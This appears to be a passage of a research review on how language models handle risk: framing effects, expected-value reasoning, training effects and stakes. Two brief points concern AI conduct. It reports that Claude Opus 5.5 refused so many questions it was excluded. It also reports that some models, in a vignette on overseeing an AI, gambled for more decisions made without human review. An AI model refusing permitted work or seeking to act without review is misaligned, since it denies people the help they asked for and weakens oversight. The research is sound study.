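GPT-5 drafted 288 hypothetical scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240, split evenly among four areas (healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights). In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one, and the neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each scenario appears in all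 three versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, which makes 240 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 prompts. Seven models received each prompt in a fresh conversation, at the setting that makes replies most repeatable. They had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues grouped each model's responses to the three versions of a scenario at the same probability. Switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of the 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). The recommendation reversed between yes and no in only 42 groups (0.63%). The remaining changes, 98% of the total, were into or out of "uncertain". Loss wording moved the recommendation from uncertain to no in 1,301 groups and from yes to uncertain in 681, so at least 92% of the changes made it less favourable to acting.

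| | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini raises the average, and the other six models average about 27%. GPT-5 changed its advice in a third of groups, although Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models largely ignore gain and loss wording in lottery choices. The difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. A lottery prompt gives the payoffs, so a model can calculate the expected value. The startup prompt doesn't give the payoff from a positive outcome or the loss from a failure, so a model can't calculate an expected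 value, and "uncertain" is a defensible answer at any of the four probabilities. The wording seems to influence whether the model commits to an answer or holds back.

Loss wording raised risk ratings most when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 at an 80% chance. At 20%, loss wording also replaces the 20% in the prompt with a larger number, an 80% chance of no positive outcome, so models may be reacting to the size of the figure as well as to the negative wording. Three annotators who did not know which wording had produced each reply also judged that replies to loss wording presented more risk and gave more direct guidance.

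Some of the recommendations could have changed by chance. To check this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each prompt to three of the models three times. Replies to identical prompts disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while replies to the gain and loss versions of a scenario disagreed in 34.3%, so ordinary variation explains only a small part of the effect. The rate of disagreement between gain and loss versions still differed widely between models, from 56.5% for GPT-4o mini to 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was less than half its rate on the full benchmark, so the choice of scenarios and the style of the prompt may greatly affect a single model's score.

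### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues call their remedy probability canonicalisation, which means putting every probability into one standard form before the model sees it:

1. Take the probability in the prompt and the outcome it refers to, such as a 40% chance of no positive outcome.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome, here a 60% chance of a positive one.
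3. Replace the original statement with a sentence that gives both probabilities, and ask for advice as before.

On the 32 conversational scenarios, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the rise in risk ratings disappeared.

Canonicalisation turns "a 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of no success" into the same sentence, so the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% disagreement is about the rate at which the model's answers to identical prompts differ anyway. Canonicalisation therefore removes the wording difference from the input but doesn't change how sensitive the model is to wording.

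Zhang and colleagues also tried an instruction, which is a better test of the model itself. They told the models to identify both probabilities and to base their advice on those and the facts of the scenario, not on positive or negative phrasing. This reduced the disagreement rate only to 22.8%, about two-thirds of its original level. An expected-value scaffold may therefore be unreliable if it depends on a model to write down the probabilities and then ignore how the prompt expressed them. It seems safer to convert the numbers before the model starts on the decision. The conversion was easy in this study because each prompt had a slot for the probability sentence. In an email or a medical report, a system, often another language model, would first have to find the probability and work out which outcome it belongs to.

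Complete descriptions seem to help people as well. McKenzie and colleagues recount a 1995 experiment in which Kühberger described the sure option in the disease problem in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, and the framing effect disappeared.

None of this makes the advice better. A model that answered "uncertain" to every prompt would be consistent but useless. Most of the scenarios have no correct answer because they don't specify the user's preferences or everything at stake, and Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish consistency from correctness. The standard sentence is itself a choice of wording. Their example puts success first, and putting failure first might make the advice consistently more cautious. Canonicalisation also doesn't change the description of the payoffs, and if that description is misleading, even models trained to maximise expected value can fail.

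Some questions contain no probability to rewrite. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested models on patients' questions about medical treatments. The models' answers about the same evidence agreed less often when one question was worded positively and the other negatively. The effect was about as strong for plain-language questions as for technical ones.

### Military crises, a championship game and bare mathematics

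In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) varied the subject of the decision as well as the wording. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each model played a role, such as a chief executive, a coach or a head of state, in a hypothetical one-shot decision. The safe option gained 0.5 points for certain, the middle option had a 50% chance of 1 point, and the boldest had a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three had an expected value of 0.5. In the loss versions, the same points stood for losses prevented or recovered.

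Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. A positive number means more risk-taking under loss wording, and the largest possible effect is 2.

| Scenario | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
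| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Trade route dispute | −0.36 to +0.08 |

Payne's results only partly support the conclusion that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. In English, the border dispute and the maritime crisis moved all five models in the expected direction, while neither the merger nor the career change did so for all five. But the largest effect by far came from a civilian scenario, the championship game. The models also stayed cautious in the geopolitical scenarios, choosing the boldest option once in 720 English-language decisions, compared with 86% of the time in the loss version of the championship game.

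A more basic problem is that the two versions often describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A sure half point is almost no help to a coach who is that far behind, and GPT-4o's explanation for gambling was much the same. The result in the career scenario may have reversed for a similar reason, since only the loss version places the guaranteed job in "a stable field". Payne's results therefore mix the effects of wording and circumstances.

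Calculating expected value did not reliably remove the effect of the wording. In one military scenario with loss wording, o3 calculated that all three options had an expected value of 0.5 and then chose to deploy forces. In another reply, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate. Because the options tied, the choice depended on other considerations, such as deterrence and casualties.

Payne then replaced the story with symbols, giving GPT-4o and o3 a starting point (below the reference point in the loss version), three probability distributions and a formula for value. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 replies, regardless of version. Payne sees this as strong evidence that the biases come from the language of the scenarios. However, the prompt stated that value was linear and asked for the action with the highest expected value, so a tie was the only correct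 answer. The experiment shows that both models can calculate expected value, but it doesn't show what they would choose if given the numbers without a rule.

A variant in which the models had to pick one option is more informative, because the prompt did not say how to break the tie. Both models took the sure option in all 399 valid replies, in both the gain and loss versions. Anyone who builds an expected-value scaffold should probably specify a rule for ties, because the model may otherwise default to the sure option.

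### When the wording carries information

A framing effect is a mistake only if the two descriptions give the listener the same information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that this requires more than logical equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent only if the listener also learns nothing relevant from the speaker's decision to use one and not the other. Formally, suppose a speaker is more likely to say "A" when some fact C is true:

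P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Then, by Bayes' rule, hearing "A" makes C more probable.

In one of their experiments, people read the disease problem with both outcomes of each programme spelled out, said which programme they preferred, and then described the options to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described that programme in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thinks either preference equally likely, hearing the sure programme described with "saved" raises the probability that the speaker prefers it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%. Hearing "die" lowers it to about 27%. A listener who trusts the speaker's judgement therefore has some reason to favour the programme the speaker seems to prefer.

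This does not fully explain the original disease problem, which words both programmes as gains or both as losses. Sher and McKenzie's speakers tended to describe the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the information account is not well established for choices between a sure thing and a gamble. It has much better support when someone describes a single option by its success or failure rate, which is close to what happens in FrameBench-HPS. A user who mentions a 40% chance that an investment will not work out may well be more worried than one who mentions a 60% chance that it will. More cautious advice could be a sensible response to that worry.

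People seem to treat wording as evidence about the speaker. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people, in which framing effects were consistently smaller when the speaker was a competitor rather than a collaborator. The same design would work on language models. A prompt could say that a worried user, a salesperson or a coin toss had determined the wording. If the model is drawing an inference from the wording, its advice should change least for the coin toss. Even if it is, one choice of words is weak evidence, and it would be hard to justify changing the advice in 63% of cases, as GPT-4o mini did.

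McKenzie and colleagues give another reason not to call every framing effect an error. A person may have no settled preference between two options, and then neither choice is wrong. Some people also do not want to be immune to wording. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments by Frisch in which people who had shown the effect in the disease problem then considered both versions together. Between 31% and 53% of them did not think the two versions called for the same answer.

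How an agent should treat gain or loss wording depends on who wrote it. A seller who writes "90% success rate" in a brochure has chosen the flattering version, and the agent loses little by converting it to a standard form. Converting the principal's own wording is riskier, because it may remove the only sign that the principal fears failure.

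## How training moved models towards expected value

The way a gamble is presented strongly affects some models' choices and barely affects others'. Ge and colleagues tested twenty models and found two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. Conversational models, which are trained mainly to follow instructions and chat, often did not.

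### Three gambles, twenty models and 360 people

The twenty models were seven leading ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, seven smaller open-weight models, and six versions of Olmo 3 that the Allen Institute for AI saved during training. They faced the same three hypothetical choices as 360 people in the United States.

| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
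| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the options and turned every gain into a loss of the same size. Some questions gave the odds, while others instead listed 20 or 100 past outcomes of each option. These variations, combined with three kinds of instruction about explaining the answer, made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

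Ge and colleagues measured how similar two choosers were by correlating, across all the questions, how often each picked a given option. The three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an expected-payoff maximiser, while the leading conversational models were all below 0.5. People's correlation with the maximiser was only 0.14, probably because the gambles resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value. The conversational models weren't much like people either, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the closest at 0.42.

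A low correlation does not necessarily mean a large loss. Choosing the worse option costs 36 cents in the first pair and $500 in the second, but the two choices count equally as disagreements with the maximiser.

The correlations also depend mostly on the lists of past outcomes, which made up 288 of the 324 questions. Twenty draws are too few to show whether a 33% chance of $100 has a higher expected value than a 34% chance of $96, because the averages of two such lists typically differ by more than $10 by chance. A model could agree almost perfectly with the maximiser on these questions only if the maximiser also used the average of the outcomes shown. High agreement is therefore evidence that a model does accurate arithmetic on long lists, and weaker evidence of how it handles unknown odds.

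Showing past outcomes instead of odds changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 only a little, and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. The conversational models moved much further from the expected-value maximiser. People, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser when they saw past outcomes.

Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers when the options swapped places, while the order strongly affected conversational models. The result for gains and losses needs more care. Ge and colleagues did not reword a single outcome, as the disease problem does. Turning a gain into an equal loss reverses the ranking by expected value, so they counted a chooser as consistent if its choices reversed too:

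consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of replies that pick a given option. By this measure, someone who takes a sure gain of $3,500 but gambles to avoid a sure loss of $3,500 is perfectly consistent, although that is the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who takes the sure option both times scores zero. A coin-tosser scores a perfect 1, both here and on the measure for order. This may be why people looked so much more consistent than conversational models. Their pooled answers were closer to an even split, which raises both scores.

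### Pairs of models with and without mathematical training

Ge and colleagues attribute the split to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from open-weight models that have both a conversational and a reasoning version. The table gives the fitted decisiveness (β) of each version. A β near zero means the choices are close to a coin toss. The search for the best-fitting β stopped at 1,000.

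| | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past outcomes, gains | Past outcomes, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

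With stated odds, the reasoning version of each model is far more decisive. With past outcomes, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 loses nearly all of that advantage, perhaps because it can multiply a payoff by a probability but cannot reliably average a long list. Olmo 3 is the same size and keeps its advantage, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. (The conversational Qwen2.5's figures for past outcomes mean little, since the same fit gave it a value exponent of 48.)

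The leading models also differ most in decisiveness. When the questions stated the odds, their value exponents all fell between 0.79 and 0.93, whether or not they were reasoning models. This could mean that training made models less erratic without changing their risk attitude, but three pairs of gambles are too few to establish that. The best estimate of GPT-5.1's value exponent is 0.87, which lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35, because very different curves fit equally well. A value exponent of 0.87, which makes the value curve flatten as payoffs grow, reproduces the maximiser's choice in every pair when combined with a weighting exponent of 0.81. So does a value exponent of 1.33, which makes the curve steepen, combined with a weighting exponent of 1.16.

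The Olmo versions help show when the change happens. Olmo's developers trained it first to imitate written examples, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With stated odds, the 7B reasoning version was already close to the maximiser after the first stage. Ge and colleagues report no systematic effect of the later stages, but their figures for past outcomes suggest otherwise. Decisiveness for gains rose from 22 after the first stage to the limit of 1,000 after the second, and the 32B model also improved.

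Olmo's developers made the conversational version by taking the reasoning version after its first training stage and training it on conversational examples. Its decisiveness with stated odds fell from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses, so training can evidently also move a model away from expected value.

These comparisons don't show whether reasoning versions make better choices because they were trained differently or because they write more before they answer. A conversational model might do as well if it always wrote out the calculation.

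### Five generations of GPT

Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar trend in models with extended reasoning turned off. They tested fifteen OpenAI models, from five generations between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 and in up to three sizes, on their hypothetical gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens. In this task, perfect risk neutrality appears as a certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The smallest size, nano, fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, while the middle size, mini, rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to a slightly risk-seeking 10.02 in GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

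Certainty equivalents also varied less with changes to the prompt in newer generations and in larger models, with a few exceptions around GPT-5.4. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by asking for the answer in three formats, swapping the options, presenting the eleven sure amounts together or separately, and requesting an explanation before the answer in only some prompts.

They then gave four current models a harder test, with dozens of rewordings and added sentences. Some versions gave the instructions in the style of a drill sergeant or a detective novel. Others mentioned that it was Tuesday, or that the user's poker group would see the answer. The figures below are spreads in tokens, so lower means more stable.

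| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The first row is a standard deviation. The other rows give the largest gap between certainty equivalents, excluding the most variable fifth for rewordings and added sentences. Claude Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper describes it as the most stable. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens, about 15% of the gamble's expected value, depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or separately.

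Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the trends towards stability and neutrality have a common cause. An expected-value calculation gives the same answer however someone phrases the question, so a model that relied more on such calculations would become more stable and more neutral. The older models provide some support for this, since they were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts at once and when they explained their thinking before answering. Both conditions make it easier to work out the gamble's expected value and compare it with the alternatives.

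However, a stable model need not be maximising expected value. In three scenarios where the bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models were far from risk-neutral, yet rewording moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the range between the worst and best outcomes. In three others, where the bad outcome was simply a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, rewording moved them by 15% to 24%. Models seem to be stable when a scenario leads them to apply the same rule every time. In a bare lottery that rule is usually to maximise expected value, but when a bridge is at stake it may be to avoid the disaster, however much expected value they give up.

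### What models wrote when they gave up expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether older models chose differently because they could not do the arithmetic. They gave an older and a newer model from each of seven families 21 hypothetical situations, some with little more than token payoffs and others with a realistic story. They compared each certainty equivalent with the same model's answer to a purely numerical gamble of similar size and spread.

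The situation made a clear difference in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. In the Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, the number of affected situations fell from between 5 and 13 to at most one. Nearly all the shifts that remained in the newer models came from Llama, Kimi and GLM. Unusually, Llama 4 Maverick is more cautious than its predecessor when given only numbers, and adding a story moves it back towards risk neutrality.

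Mikaelson and colleagues then examined the reasons the models wrote when they chose the option with the lower expected value. They collected all 13,538 such choices from the realistic stories and one token game with money attached. Two AI judges from other developers classified the replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third judge settled disagreements.

All but three models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose against it. Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where they explained up to 11%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 worked out which option had the higher expected value and then often rejected it because of something in the story, but their successors did this less often.

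The change also appears in replies that chose the option with the higher expected value. In all seven families, the share of these replies that never discussed the scenario was higher for the newer model, with the largest rise in GPT, from 35% to 93%. Newer models seem more willing to choose by calculation alone, and whether this is an improvement depends on whether the ignored details mattered to the principal.

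The explanation fits the GPT family less well than the others. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 52% of its departures from expected value and Llama 3.3 in only 31%, too few to conclude that either model usually calculated first. Across all GPT replies, including those that followed expected value, the share that stated an expected value rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6. GPT-4o may sometimes have calculated without writing it down. The written reasons may also not be the real ones, since a model can plausibly justify a choice that it reached in some other way.

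There can also be more than one expected value to calculate. In one scenario, a pension fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal probability. The average return is 7%, but averaging the final wealth gives

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

times the original sum, against 1.97 for a sure 7%. A model that averages returns would find the two options equal, while one that averages wealth would prefer the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 replies, mostly from newer models, that used compound growth, a geometric mean or expected log utility in place of the simple average. They counted these separately from arithmetic errors.

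Claude Opus was not among the seven families, and it does not fit the trend. Opus 5 is much more risk-averse than the other leading models, and Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis. They conclude that greater scale does not inevitably make a model risk-neutral.

### Scale and expected utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models' choices follow expected utility, which is a weaker requirement than maximising expected value. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. They did the same for lotteries over the outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility calculated from its outcomes. The match was closer for models that scored higher on a broad test of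 knowledge, which served as a stand-in for scale. This agrees with the trend towards calculation, but it does not imply risk neutrality in money or tokens, because a chooser can maximise expected utility and still be risk-averse. It also fits the failure of Gemma-2-9B, a small model, to match expected utility in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Larger models might have done better on the same test.

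### Alignment tuning and caution

Other kinds of training may have the opposite effect. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, concluded that alignment tuning, which teaches a model to be harmless, helpful and honest, makes it more risk-averse. They began with 50 models available in January 2025, many of them small. Each model described its own attitude to risk, rated its willingness to take risks, and completed three hypothetical investment tasks, 100 times each. They prompted the models to give only their answers, without reasoning.

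Models with better scores on a commercial safety ranking tended to be more cautious, but the relationship was weak. In the two tasks Ouyang and colleagues highlight, the safety score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they tuned five models on 178 questions with good and bad answers, taken from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Mistral 7B, which started with the least alignment training, changed the most.

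| | Before tuning | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 is safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Investment in a share index fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

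Tuning for all three qualities lowered every score. Tuning for a single quality had more mixed effects, and the versions tuned only for helpfulness or only for honesty put more into the index fund than the original model did.

Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduced risk appetite by 2% to 8%. They had 500 replies per model and task but only five changes in ethics scores to compare, so the estimate depends heavily on a few models. GPT-4o, which was already highly aligned, barely changed in ethics score or risk appetite.

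Some of the apparent caution may reflect how models read the betting question rather than their attitude to risk. The question offers a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". If the player also keeps the stake after a win, each dollar bet has an expected profit of 15.5 cents (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155), and a risk-neutral player should bet everything. If the payout includes the stake, each dollar bet has an expected loss of 17.5 cents (0.33 × 1.5 − 0.67 = −0.175), and the same player should bet nothing.

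When given a choice among six gambles, the fully tuned Mistral chose option B in all 100 replies. It did so again when prompted to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, even though option A was the only one without risk. If tuning had simply made the model more cautious, it should have switched to A when prompted to be risk-averse. Tuning on so few examples may instead have left it with a fixed answer to this question. A comparison with models tuned on the same number of unrelated questions would help separate this effect from greater caution.

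Ouyang and colleagues also had the Mistral versions read companies' earnings calls and forecast changes in capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average forecast fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the fully tuned one. They interpret this drop as excessive caution. But they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as zero, so a model that had become more reluctant to guess would produce the same average as one that expected no growth.

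### Whether the findings conflict

The Ouyang and Mikaelson teams both tested GPT-4o, and they broadly agree that this older model was cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues pool gambles on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and lower numbers mean more caution. GPT-4o averaged 0.17, the lowest of their seven older models. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, it described itself as risk-neutral in 99% of the answers it gave, but it averaged 2.73 when choosing among six gambles, where a risk-neutral chooser would pick 5 or 6.

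The studies also examined different kinds of training. Ouyang and colleagues added a little alignment tuning to existing models, while Ge and colleagues compared models with and without training in mathematical reasoning. A developer can do both to the same model. The reasoning Olmo allows a partial check of Ouyang's result, because one of its later training stages taught it to prefer better answers over worse ones, much as alignment tuning does. That stage did not make the model more cautious when the odds were stated. But the stage did not specifically train harmlessness or honesty, so this evidence is not enough to establish a conflict with Ouyang's result.

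Asking for only the answer probably matters too, because it discourages a model from writing out a calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older GPT models were further from risk-neutral under the same restriction. Two early reasoning models in Ouyang's sample, o1-preview and o1-mini, could still calculate privately before replying. On the betting question, o1-preview's bets averaged $4.10 with a standard deviation of $4.85. The largest possible standard deviation for bets between $0 and $10 with that average is about $4.92, so almost all its bets must have been close to $0 or $10. A risk-neutral player would bet either nothing or everything, depending on how the rules are read. The bets of o1-mini were nearly as extreme, whereas GPT-4 usually bet about $4.

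The same models followed expected value less closely when choosing among the six gambles. The prompt printed each option's expected return, which was highest for options 5 and 6, but o1-preview's choices averaged 3.54 and o1-mini's averaged 4.08. Private reasoning did not guarantee a risk-neutral choice even when the prompt supplied these figures.

The two bodies of work are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that alignment tuning has the most influence when a model answers without calculating. One could test this by tuning a current reasoning model on the 178 questions that Ouyang and colleagues used. If the idea is right, the tuned model should become more cautious when it has to answer immediately, but hardly change when it can work out the expected values first.

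## How stakes, beneficiaries and settings change a model's choices

A principal could test an agent on low-stakes lotteries before trusting it with anything important, but the test is useful only if the risk attitude it measures carries over to larger sums, to choices for other people and to tasks that look nothing like a lottery. Even GPT-5.6 becomes more cautious when the stakes are high enough, although it follows expected value almost exactly in the token gamble and hardly reacts to rewording.

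### From $10 to $10 million

In one test, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a hypothetical gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability. They raised the expected value in steps from $10 to $10 million and compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts. They stated the gamble's expected value in the prompt and asked for an explanation before the answer. The table gives approximate risk premiums as a share of the expected value.

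| | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

Claude Sonnet 5's 24% premium means settling for about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The premium on this gamble cannot exceed 50%, because the worst outcome is half the expected value, so 24% is almost half the maximum.

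Expected utility theory roughly predicts a premium that rises with the stakes for a person with fixed wealth. Someone with log utility and about $6 million would pay the same 8% premium as GPT-5.6 at the top of the range. The theory fits much less well at the bottom, where someone with log utility would pay Sonnet's 10% premium on a gamble between $5 and $15 only if their total wealth were about $3. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned people's caution about large sums from their training data, or that alignment training made them careful when the stakes are high. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

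Whatever the cause, a trial with small sums can mislead about how a model will handle large ones. A fund manager who tested GPT-5.6 with a few dollars would find it risk-neutral, and might then give it the whole portfolio, which it would manage cautiously.

The flat results also depend on the prompt. In the same study's purely numerical gambles, which paid either nothing or double the expected value, Llama 4 Maverick's risk premium rose from 15% at an expected value of $4 to 38% at $200. The wider gamble explains only part of the difference. GLM-5.2's premium rose from 31% to 68%, so it valued a 50% chance of $400 at about $65. It was risk-neutral, however, when it played the 20-token gamble for itself.

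### Choosing for a person or for another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a person or another language model. In the last two cases, they prompted the model to estimate the recipient's preferences. The gamble was again an even chance of 20 tokens or none, for which a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

| | For itself | For a person | For another AI | Change for a person when a token is worth $10 |
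|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | +0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | −0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | −0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | −0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | +0.06 |

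Five of the nine models (Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama) reliably distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. Kimi and Opus came close to 7.5, the value that the 1992 human parameters imply for this gamble, so their caution may be a fair guess about an average person, though it could still be a bad guess about a particular principal. GPT-5.6 gave the same answer for every recipient, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to estimate what a person would prefer.

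The last column shows what happened when the prompt gave the person's tokens a cash value. When the recipient was an AI, the tokens instead determined how much extra computing power it would get, or how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful behaviour. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. When Opus chose for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens with computing power at stake and by 1.06 with steering at stake. Gemini's choices shifted reliably only when a person's money was at stake, and GPT-5.6 showed no reliable shift for any of the stakes.

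The effects of changing the recipient and the payoff were roughly additive. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by 0.39 tokens when it chose for a person and by another 0.67 when the tokens became dollars, for a total of 1.06. If this holds elsewhere, a tester could measure the two effects separately and predict their combined effect. But Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to persuade the models that anyone would receive anything, so the results show how models respond to a description of consequences.

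### Thirteen realistic situations

Each of the benchmark's thirteen vignettes offers a choice between a sure middling result and an even chance of a better or a worse one. Six are about people and cover a drug for a neurological disease, a pension fund, crops in a drought, a subway extension, a school curriculum and the release of wolves into a park. The other seven are about an AI system's own computing speed, user ratings, energy, training data, tools, number of users and freedom to act without review.

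The stories made little difference to most of the leading models. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all thirteen stories much as it answered similar gambles without a story, and GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same for all but the pension fund story. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious in nine of the thirteen than in similar gambles without a story.

Opus's choices shifted most when it chose between two rules for overseeing an AI. The first rule lets the AI make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review. The second allows either 80 or 10, with equal probability. Opus chose a guaranteed 14 over this gamble, which has an expected value of 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, and that the possibility of errors made the second rule unreliable. Gemini and GPT-5.6 compared the gamble's expected value of 45 with a guaranteed 34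 and took the gamble.

This vignette probably does not measure risk attitude. A certainty equivalent makes sense only if the chooser wants more of the payoff, and Opus's explanation contradicts that assumption. The vignette also attributes the bad outcome to errors in the rule, which is a reason to distrust the rule even if the gamble succeeds. An agent that declines extra autonomy here may still be willing to take risks with money.

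### The pension fund

The pension fund is a better test because everyone involved wants higher returns. The model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers and must put all the money into one of two funds. One pays a fixed annual return for ten years, and the experimenters varied that return. The other is the gamble described earlier, with an even chance of 12% or 2% a year.

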